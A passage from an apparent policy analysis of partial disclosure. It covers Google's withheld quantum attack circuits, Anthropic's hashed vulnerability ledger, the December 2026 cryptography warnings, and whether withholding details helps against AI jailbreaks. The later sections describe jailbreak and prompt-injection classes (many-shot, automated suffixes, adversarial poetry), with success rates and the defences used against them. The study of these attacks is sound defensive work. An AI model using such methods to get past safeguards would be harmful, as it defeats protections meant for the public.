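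The publicity sped up open research on the attack. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public competition to shrink the same point-addition circuit, which Gidney calls a direct consequence of the Google paper. The bibliography of *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) lists a Drake among the competition's authors, probably Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who also put his name to the paper that withheld the circuits. It also includes a September estimate that the attack would take 26 days on a slower type of quantum computer with only 20,000 qubits. Both attackers and the people who have to decide how soon to replace their systems can read this research.

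Defenders acted on the warning without seeing the circuits. Symbolic Software, a firm that advises on cryptography, told its clients to design every new system to resist quantum computers, starting immediately. It reasoned that acting too early wastes some engineering work and bandwidth, while acting too late permanently exposes keys and old messages. The firm needed a believable estimate of the computing resources an attack would take, but it didn't need to know how Google had achieved that figure. This is the best evidence that the approach worked. However, an open paper would presumably have had the same effect, and perhaps a stronger one, because the firm also complained that the evidence was "not yet conclusive". It asked independent teams to reproduce the result, which Schrottenloher's paper did.

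Google announced its 2029 deadline shortly before the paper came out, so the deadline was not a result of the paper. The people who set the date may have known what Gidney had found the year before, in which case the discovery influenced the deadline without any disclosure.

Symbolic Software is more worried about the precedent. Google's team is so credible that most readers would have believed its estimate without a proof. If withholding the method becomes normal, less careful groups will do it too, and their proofs may cover even less of what they announce. Trail of Bits adds that defenders learn from the details when an ordinary embargo ends. A zero-knowledge proof can show that replacing a system is urgent, but defenders learn nothing about the attack from it.

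A zero-knowledge proof might work better in other cases. Gidney's team had already published the key technique, in a small field with several experts close behind. A group with a more unusual idea, and no earlier papers hinting at it, could probably keep its method secret for longer. A little-known group would also gain more from a proof, because people would have little reason to take its word.

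### Fingerprints of unpatched flaws

On April 7, 2026, a week after Google's paper, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious undisclosed flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and browser. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company gave only about 50 organisations access to the model, including Microsoft and Apple.

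More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. They included hashes in the post, each the fingerprint of a report or a working exploit, and promised to publish the document behind each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic lists 15 of these hashes by type, including two for attacks on browsers, one for a way past a phone's lock screen and three for flaws in cryptography software.

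The hashes prove almost nothing until the documents are published. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Once a document is out, readers can confirm that the company had it in April and judge whether the flaw was real and serious. They still can't tell from the hash whether the model found the flaw alone or how many failed attempts came first. The 15 hashes also provide no evidence for the thousands of other flaws.

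Another weakness of the technique is that someone could publish a thousand hashes of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. The remedy is a public list from which no entry is ever removed. Anthropic now keeps one for all the flaws its models find. By November 2, the list had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects to the maintainers, who had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

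According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a structured document that contains the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the exploit. At first the public sees only the hash and a date. Once the maintainers have the report, the ledger adds the flaw's severity. The project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends. This gives attackers less information than Project Zero's notices do. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries but keeps their hashes.

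Outsiders still have to take two important things on trust. The first is the "date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or put it online. A hash proves that a document existed only from the day somebody else saw the hash, so anyone who wants to rely on the dates needs an independent copy of the page. The second is that different hashes refer to different flaws. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates, which nobody outside could have discovered from the hashes.

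Outside reviewers can catch such problems, and Anthropic pays six security firms to check its findings. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, though that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The model finds flaws faster than the firms can check them, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws went straight to the maintainers without this check.

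The reviewers also found that the model's severity ratings were less reliable for the flaws it rated critical. In April they had agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues suggested that, if this held, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws. The overall rate in November was almost the same, at 88% of 1,868. But of the 302 flaws that the model had rated critical, the reviewers agreed on only 170, or 56%, and rated most of the others one level lower. A hash of the reports would not have shown which ratings were wrong.

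## What did the cryptography warnings of December 2026 achieve and give away?

In the first week of December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies urged organisations to replace some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AI companies had found weaknesses in it, but nobody said which kinds of cryptography were weak or published a hash or a proof, as Google had done in March. The warning was an existence notice that included a remedy, and within hours an outside expert had used the remedy to work out a likely target.

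Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published unrelated results about a different kind of cryptography, and many people confused the two.

| Date | What happened | Which discovery it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 16 | Anthropic privately shared its lattice results with several cryptographers | The published lattice work |
| Late November | Rumours spread, and a new expert group announced itself | The lattice work, as it turned out |
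| November 30 | Anthropic published the results, and the group assessed them | The lattice work |
| December 2 | The National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory, three government bodies issued a statement, and eight companies endorsed the advice | The withheld findings |
| December 3 | The standards agency NIST issued a statement, and Google announced changes to Chrome | Apparently the lattice work for NIST, and probably the withheld findings for Chrome |
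| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the withheld findings were theirs | The withheld findings |

### The results that Anthropic published

NIST has chosen post-quantum cryptographic algorithms to replace RSA and elliptic curves. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Another, ML-DSA, produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

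Rumours about Anthropic's work on lattices spread before the work was public. Knodel recounts that on November 26 *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find. Then a cryptic post on X pointed people to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement. The appearance of the group, which had 21 members according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), added to the rumours.

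The group's statement was much calmer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a large quantum computer and becomes efficient only as a parameter n grows. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, the running time is n^(O(log n)), which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so the attack weakens them little. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. The group called the scale of the attack "galactic". Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), published a day later, also concluded that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography.

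This was coordinated disclosure with a 14-day embargo, followed by full publication and, on the same day, a verdict from outside experts. The experts expected others to improve the attack and did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the real standards. They still recommended moving to those standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace.

### The findings that the companies withheld

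The withheld findings concern the older systems. On December 2 the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American secrets, told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". The same day, it said in a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026).

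NIST said very little in the statement it posted late on December 3, and named no algorithm. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, told organisations to move to them faster, and promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old ones. Soghoian points out that the confidence seems to refer to Anthropic's published research, so readers learned nothing from it about the secret findings.

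Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are also keeping the exact dates of discovery secret. They did not explain why, but the dates might help a rival guess how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses.

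### How the advice pointed to a target

The NSA's advisory told operators which algorithms to look for in their systems, and which ones they could use until post-quantum versions were ready. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, compared these lists the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that elliptic curves using 256-bit numbers were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The two most common are P-256, a government standard, and Curve25519, which many messaging apps use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

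1. The NSA wants everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, by which it means ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It therefore has no new worry about either.
2. The news came from AI companies, and the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum computers. A better quantum attack would not be an urgent threat without a machine to run it, so the new attack probably runs on ordinary computers.
3. The advisory tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which use larger numbers. That includes P-256. It also names EdDSA, a signature scheme whose commonest version uses Curve25519.
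4. It lists pairing-based cryptography as well, which mostly relies on groups of about the same 256-bit size. The remaining items on the list are old methods that the web has largely abandoned.
5. As a stopgap for root keys, which vouch for all the other keys in a system, the advisory allows P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys. A footnote even allows 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment. So RSA is probably not the problem.
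6. The NSA had always advised against hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one, but now it accepts a common hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM. Valsorda took this as a sign of hurry, since that hybrid is already widely available and ML-KEM protects it even if the curve fails.

Valsorda also suggested a way to reconcile the official statements. An attack that only a few rich organisations can afford might be an immediate threat but not a widespread one.

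The third step of the argument is weak. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence of a new attack. Hurst (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA's 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected the advisory to include them with or without a discovery.

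Kobeissi and Hurst are right that the list alone proves little. Suppose a reader initially gave P-256 a 50% chance of being affected, and thought this list had a 90% chance of appearing if it was and a 70% chance if it was not. With these invented numbers, the list raises the reader's estimate only to about 56%.

The footnote about RSA is harder to explain as old policy. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, observes that NIST rates P-256 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA, and therefore stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. Yet the advisory flags P-256 but not 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett offers two explanations. Either P-256 has become weaker than 2,048-bit RSA, or the NSA knows of old equipment that can handle only 2,048-bit RSA and of none that can handle P-256 but not P-384. The second is quite plausible because the NSA writes rules for its own suppliers.

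### Why Chrome's plan revealed more

Google's announcement on December 3 was easier to interpret. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a document confirming that a key belongs to the site and signed by a company called a certificate authority. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says the company plans to stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys in Chrome starting March 15, 2027. Anyone visiting a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning.

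Garrett noticed that Chrome would keep trusting authorities' keys that use 2,048-bit RSA, which suggests that Google considers P-256 weaker. Chrome would also keep accepting P-256 for a website's own key, although it no longer accepts 1,024-bit RSA. Garrett therefore guessed that the strength of P-256 might now be between that of 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit RSA. The lower limit is very uncertain because Google may accept more risk for website keys, since a stolen website key endangers only that site, while a stolen authority key endangers every site. Still, an outsider had used two public documents to estimate the target and rough power of a secret attack.

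If Google would single out P-256 eight times in ten when it was affected and two times in ten when it was not, the reader's estimate that it was affected would rise from 56% to about 84%. That assumes Google had its own reason for singling out P-256. Google may partly have been copying the NSA, since its announcement recommends authorities that follow the NSA's older list. In that case, the two clues together would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

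Secondhand reports added to the clues. In an update to the December 3 post *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) wrote that a reliable source had called P-256 "broken". Schneier did not know the details and warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. To them, an attack that is faster than it should be can count as a break even if it is impractical. The Financial Times reported that the discoveries did not break 2,048-bit RSA, and Wang (2026) used that report to narrow the target further in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*

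*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that, as of December 6, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms or said whether the weaknesses were slight or complete.

| Claim | Standing | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed | Both companies and the US government |
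| NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them | Confirmed | Both companies |
| P-256 is "broken" in some sense | Reported | One unnamed source, through Schneier |
| 2,048-bit RSA is not broken | Reported | The Financial Times |
| The attack runs on ordinary computers | Inferred | Valsorda |
| Curve25519 is weak too | Inferred | Valsorda and, more tentatively, Garrett |
| The curve that Bitcoin uses is weak too | Inferred | Garrett, if Curve25519 is weak |
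| What the attack costs and what data it needs | Unknown | Nobody outside the small group that knows the findings |

The British government provided some outside confirmation. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement makes it much less likely that the warning was empty or exaggerated, though he also saw no immediate threat.

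Wang doubts that the discovery is new. The NSA's older list dates from 2015, and the discovery seems to have left everything on it usable for now. Wang suspects that the agency already knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves in 2015 and kept it secret for spying. If so, Kobeissi's fact would support Valsorda's conclusion instead of weakening it. But an agency that protects secrets for decades also has ordinary reasons to prefer larger numbers, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information could settle the matter.

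The leak was probably hard to avoid. The NSA would have revealed less by telling everyone to replace everything with post-quantum cryptography and leaving out the stopgaps, but many systems cannot make that change in a few weeks, and their operators had to know what was safe in the meantime. Repeating the NSA's old list was fairly good cover, since two experts could reasonably read it as routine. Changes with no routine explanation, such as Chrome's different treatment of P-256 and RSA, revealed more.

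### What defenders did with the warning

Anthropic and OpenAI will shorten the exposure window by years if they meet their new deadline for their own systems, and they plan to finish critical systems first. The public warning did not cause this, because both companies already knew about the weaknesses and could have sped up without announcing it.

Chrome's plan is better evidence for going public. Even if Google knew the secret, it could not replace other companies' keys, so it had to tell certificate authorities and websites what to change. It gave them 102 days. Garrett calculated that authorities would need new keys within about a week, because certificates they signed with the old ones after that would still be in use when Chrome stopped trusting them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also announced a move away from P-256.

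A public warning also helps people whose employers would otherwise put the work off. Hurst describes a buyer writing a contract for hardware that may run for twenty years. The buyer can now cite the advisory when the purchasing department asks why the device must be able to change its algorithms, and every supplier gets the same demand at the same time.

Not everyone is likely to hurry. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the Domain Name System so that forged answers no longer work. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and they had guidance and a pilot project to practise on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without signatures.

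Partial progress also protects less than it seems to. Switching a website to ML-KEM today doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. The problem is worse for signatures, because an attacker who can forge an old authority's signature endangers every device that still trusts that authority, even if the device also trusts its replacement. That risk ends only when the last device drops the old key.

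The advice to defenders was inconsistent. The NSA told its audience to accelerate immediately. The British agency pointed organisations back to its existing timetable, under which those with the most valuable data should finish their most important work by January 1, 2031. It still recommended a measured approach for most users. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He later backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026) describes as not very clear in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

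Some of these differences have innocent explanations. Spy agencies and military commands keep secrets for decades, so they have more to fear from an enemy who records their traffic now. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA already had a January 1 deadline for its post-quantum rules, so it would probably have pressed its suppliers that month anyway. But an ordinary administrator reading all of this on December 3 could reasonably have concluded either that there were four years left or that there was no time left.

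The lattice results also risked delaying the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices behind both, and two days later the government told everyone to switch to them quickly. Someone who confused the two discoveries could easily have decided to wait and stayed on the weaker system.

### Markets and hurried upgrades

Investors reacted faster than administrators. Bitcoin payments rely on elliptic curve signatures. The Rupture Brief puts Bitcoin's price near $59,600 at the close on December 1, the day before the warning, and near $43,200 on the afternoon of December 5, a fall of about 28%. The companies' reassuring statement that day raised the price by about $1,400 in three minutes, but the gain disappeared within hours. Holders wanted to know whether Bitcoin's mathematics was safe, and the companies had not addressed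 that in the statement.

The fall in price may have been reasonable, since Bitcoin is riskier than buyers thought if the 256-bit curves are weak. Some owners also protected themselves. Hours after the warning, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer address types. But many people sold without knowing whether the discovery affected them, and an owner who sold because of Prince's broader warning may have lost money unnecessarily. On December 3, Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported the price at a two-year low under a headline about that warning.

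The rushed upgrades that worry Soghoian would take longer to cause harm. In the late 1990s, organisations spent years planning and testing before they changed software that could not handle the year 2000. The new upgrades might be as large a change, without that preparation. Soghoian points to a recent outage at the US aviation authority as an example of what a careless network change can do. By December 6 there were no reports that the new warnings had caused such a failure, but most of the work had barely begun.

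Nor were there reports of attacks, though, as with Spectre, quiet spying might never produce any.

### Would naming the algorithms have helped?

People who followed the episode disagreed about how much to say and when. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wanted the companies to publish the findings, or at least to name the affected algorithms. Soghoian blamed the panic on the lack of solid information but did not go as far as asking for the method. NIST said almost nothing, and the most useful technical details came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

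Others thought the public already had too much to react to. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the move to new cryptography was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Knodel argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and wished everyone had held off commenting until the disclosure was ready. That is good advice for the lattice results, since the full papers and an expert assessment were only days away, but it is harder to follow after December 2, because nobody had promised a date for releasing the details.

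The companies defended doing the research more than withholding the method. They cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, but it also implies that adversaries may find the method themselves, so it supports an early warning better than withholding the method for long. OpenAI itself seems to have been uneasy about such research. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematics that might break cryptography. Schneier thought stopping would help for only a few months, until freely available models caught up.

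The search model gives a rough idea of how much naming the algorithms would have helped attackers. The warning had already narrowed the suspects to public-key cryptography, because that is the kind post-quantum standards replace. This left RSA and elliptic curves as the main candidates. An attacker who had been dividing a search evenly between the two would have doubled their chance of success each month by learning that the answer was elliptic curves. By the break-even rule, naming the algorithms would still have been worthwhile if it shortened the exposure window by about 30%.

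After Valsorda's post, officially naming the curves would have helped attackers even less. An attacker who found the post's inference convincing might already have put 80% of their effort into elliptic curves. Official confirmation would have raised that to 100% and increased the chance of success by a quarter. To offset that, naming the curves would have needed to shorten the window by only about 11%. These figures leave out new attackers whom an official announcement might have attracted, though the warning had already been on front pages for days.

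Hurst thinks defenders can do without a name, because their next step is the same either way. They should switch to a hybrid with ML-KEM, find out where they use old algorithms, and make those easier to replace. An operator who simply follows the NSA's list will also get rid of P-256 without learning why.

Naming the weak algorithm matters more to operators who can't switch yet. Garrett describes security chips called TPMs, which store a device's secret key so that a thief cannot copy it. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. RSA is much slower on them, so moving every device to it makes sense only if P-256 is the weak one. An operator who believed Prince's first post would have thought both options were bad and seen no reason to change.

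Even then the name would solve only half of Garrett's problem. Extracting a key from one of these chips probably costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, replacing the chip's key with a stronger one on an ordinary disk would make the device less safe. So the operator needs to know roughly how much the P-256 attack costs, and an attacker would need the same information to decide whether the search was worth funding.

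Naming the algorithms on December 2 would probably have helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders could have dealt with the weakest systems first, and many would have avoided a needless scare about RSA. Skilled attackers would have learned little that they could not read on Valsorda's blog that evening. Publishing the method would have been much riskier, because replacing elliptic curves will take years.

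This judgment depends on the inference being right. If the real weakness lies elsewhere, the companies' silence still offers some protection, and they had a better reason for it than outsiders can see. They may also have feared that naming the weakness would harm cryptocurrencies. A website can replace a P-256 key in an afternoon, but millions of Bitcoin owners would have to move their money themselves, to a type of address that Bitcoin may not yet support.

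## Does withholding work for jailbreaks?

An attacker who correctly guesses which cipher is weak still has to do very difficult mathematics. Getting past an AI model's refusals with a jailbreak rarely takes that much work. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, so someone who reads a one-sentence description of the idea may be able to write a working example within hours.

This brings the steps on the scale of detail closer together. In the Wardbook example, an attacker who knew that the reset codes were predictable still had to find the pattern and write a program. For a jailbreak, the general mechanism (step 3), the method (step 4) and a working tool (step 5) can be almost the same. The lower steps also matter less. Nearly everyone assumes that AI models can be jailbroken, so p in the search model is already close to 1, and attackers learn nothing from a notice that says only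 that a jailbreak exists. But naming the class can greatly raise λ, their monthly chance of success.

An attacker can also test a guess with a single message and see immediately whether the model refused. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts and close the account, but nobody can monitor a person who has downloaded the model. However, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, cite an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, whose makers argue that simple jailbreak success rates overstate the danger because some replies that avoid refusal contain little harmful information.

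The same jailbreak technique often works on models from several companies. If someone who finds one tells only a single developer, the other companies' models stay vulnerable. Telling every affected developer means trusting many companies to keep the secret, as happened with the Meltdown processor flaw.

Repairs also differ. Developers can quickly fix only the models they host, not those whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) people have already downloaded. Even for a hosted model, it is hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. A repair that blocks only the original wording is nearly useless, while one that blocks everything similar makes the model worse for honest users. *PatchBench* (2026) tests each repair with 30 prompts: the original jailbreak, 19 altered versions that the model should also refuse, and 10 harmless requests that it should still answer.

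### Can developers close a whole class?

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote the company as saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

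A short embargo is enough if a developer needs only an example and a little time to close a class of jailbreaks. But if the class stays open for years whatever anyone does, each description of it gives attackers something they can use for that long.

The best evidence for the second view comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They took six published classes of jailbreak and gave their defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per class, which the researchers used to train a filter that reads each message before the main model does. Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants it had never seen by 93.6%, and it blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the improvement came from the extra prompts.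 Without them, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full number.

The result is impressive, but the researchers fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting a prompt until something got through. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it. They also assume that the developer finds out about successful attacks, and say that a fast response may not be enough when a single harmful answer could do great damage. The filter does not protect a model that people can download, because they can run the model without it.

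Tests of released models offer some support to both sides. 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, reported in Hall (2026), *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the tests stopped when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Even so, the fall is large enough to suggest that a developer can fix most known jailbreaks between one model and the next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report less encouraging research by one of them, which combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of forbidden requests, so these were serious failures. But the search found them in only two of the four models, which suggests that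 some developers had already done work that others had not.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. On this view, a developer stops a class of jailbreaks by making it too expensive to use, and has to keep doing so as people find cheaper versions, so it may be wrong to call any class "closed".

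For a hosted model, this supports telling the developer privately and waiting a short time before publishing. The developer can start on a fix once it has the private report, so a public warning shortens the time the model is exposed only if the developer would otherwise have ignored or postponed the problem.

### Four attempts at different levels of detail

Since 2022, people who discovered new classes of attack on language models have tried several points on the scale.

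| Case | Who heard first | What the public got | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, 2022 | OpenAI | Nothing for over four months, then the method | 0, then 4 |
| Automated jailbreaks, 2023 | Several large developers | The method and working code | 5 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Other developers and some academics | The method | 4 |
| Adversarial poetry, 2025 | The companies whose models the team tested | The name of the class and success rates, but not the poems | 3, and arguably 4 |

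Prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads, differs from jailbreaking, but it shows what happened when a finder kept a whole attack class private. The security company Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The report stayed private until Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the same weakness on Twitter that September, as Selvi (2022) recounts in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, dated September 15, describes Twitter users making a company's GPT-3 bot say whatever they wanted.

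Preamble released its own report on September 22, after 142 days. Jon Cefalu, who had found the flaw, wrote in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that Preamble did so because the attack was being widely reported and people had started using it.

It is hard to see whom those 142 days of silence protected. OpenAI knew about the problem, but the people who ran the Twitter bot, and could have kept it away from strangers' messages, probably didn't. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* points out that prompt injection was not a critical threat in 2022 because the models of the time were so limited and isolated. That makes the silence look fairly harmless, but it also made 2022 the safest time to publish, since developers could have learned about the weakness before they connected models to anything important. Preamble could also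 have told them about a remedy it says it had already designed, which separated trusted instructions from untrusted text.

The next year, Andy Zou and colleagues instead published a way to produce jailbreaks automatically, along with the code, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had first shared early results with several large developers, and they argued that any determined team would have found the technique anyway. As Maple and colleagues note, the work showed that the same attacks could transfer between models, so the code was useful against systems that Zou's team had never studied.

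Anthropic took a middle course in April 2024 with many-shot jailbreaking, a class of attack its researchers had found. It briefed other developers in confidence, then published the method. It reasoned that the attack was simple enough for others to find soon, and that it was better to deal with the problem before models could help with a catastrophe. That November, in experiments by Peng and colleagues, the class failed completely against OpenAI's GPT-4o but still worked to some extent on two open-weight models. The briefing may have helped OpenAI, but the models differed in so many other ways that the comparison is very weak evidence.

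### The poems that stayed private

Adversarial poetry comes closest to partial disclosure in the ordinary sense. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems containing harmful requests and sent them to 25 models, which gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. In a larger test, another model turned 1,200 standard requests into verse, which raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%. The researchers named the attack class in their title but left out the poems, and printed a harmless verse about baking a cake instead.

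They had contacted the companies before publishing. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, only Anthropic had replied.

The researchers' two statements about the withheld poems are hard to reconcile. They told Wired that the verse was "too dangerous to share with the public", according to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*. But TechPlugged's *Study shows poetic prompts can jailbreak major AI chatbots* reports that they also said making similar prompts was "probably easier than one might think". If the second statement is right, withholding the poems stopped people who would have copied and pasted them, but did little to stop anyone willing to spend a little time writing their own.

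The lab also disclosed more in its later work. In May 2026, about six months after the first paper, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) included the template that the lab had used to rewrite requests automatically. This is a common problem for groups that keep working on a subject after withholding part of it. Google's quantum team had the same problem because its earlier papers contained most of what an outsider needed to rebuild its secret circuit.

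No independent team seems to have published a reconstruction of the poems. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discusses the original result and its wide press coverage, but appears to be a commentary rather than a repeat of the experiment. The lack of a reconstruction could mean that withholding worked, but it would be weak evidence of that if attackers needed only the name of the attack class and had no reason to recover those particular poems.

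Naming the class did not lead developers to fix the wider weakness. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani et al., April 2026), from the same lab, tested related kinds of rewriting on 31 models. Harmful requests succeeded 3.84% of the time in their original form and about 55% when rewritten. The study did not test poetry again, so developers may have fixed that weakness but not the related ones. Success rates ranged from about 17% against Anthropic's models to more than 65% against those of several other companies. Before the first paper came out, the 1,200 automatically written poems had shown a similar gap, succeeding 5% of the time against Anthropic's models and 72% against DeepSeek's. How well a model resists therefore seems to depend much more on its developer than on how much a paper reveals.

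Withholding probably helps most before an attack class has a public name, while developers are working on a fix. Once the name is public, withholding examples is still sensible because it has little downside and stops the laziest attackers, but it isn't a reliable defense for long.

### A benchmark that keeps its attacks secret

The industry consortium MLCommons withholds much more. Its jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026, measures how well models resist known attacks. MLCommons collects these attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but does not disclose which ones it used.

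| | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The broad categories they belong to | The specific attacks, prompts, templates and code |
| Scoring | The rules, the stages of judging and the measured error rates | The judging models, their instructions and their thresholds |
| Results | An overall grade for each model, and averages for each type of harm and category of attack | Each model's results for each type of harm and category of attack |

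Maple and colleagues give two main reasons for withholding details. Publishing exact prompts and reusable templates would make misuse easier, especially of open-weight models, which nobody can update centrally. Developers could also train their models on the published prompts, or tune them to the published judge, which would raise the models' scores without making them any safer.

The second reason is stronger here. The attacks are already public somewhere, so a determined person can find them without the benchmark, but can't easily find a tested list of which attacks work best on which model. Publishing such a list would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, which is why the consortium is also cautious about detailed results.

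The consortium treats every release as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm, not the most likely one. For each type of harm, it considered how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether attackers lack information or physical materials. For weapons of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average result across all the models.

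The consortium reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation. It plans to publish results for each model eventually, because child-safety experts said they would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. A member organisation suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which the first version can't provide reliably. The results are therefore being withheld partly because of concerns about accuracy, which better measurements could resolve.

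Auditors and trusted researchers can ask to see the full evidence under controlled conditions, including the attacks, the models' answers and the scores. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody can check a secret test, but its value depends on who does the checking. The reviews so far include one in which a member organisation examined the attack code, which is useful but not fully independent.

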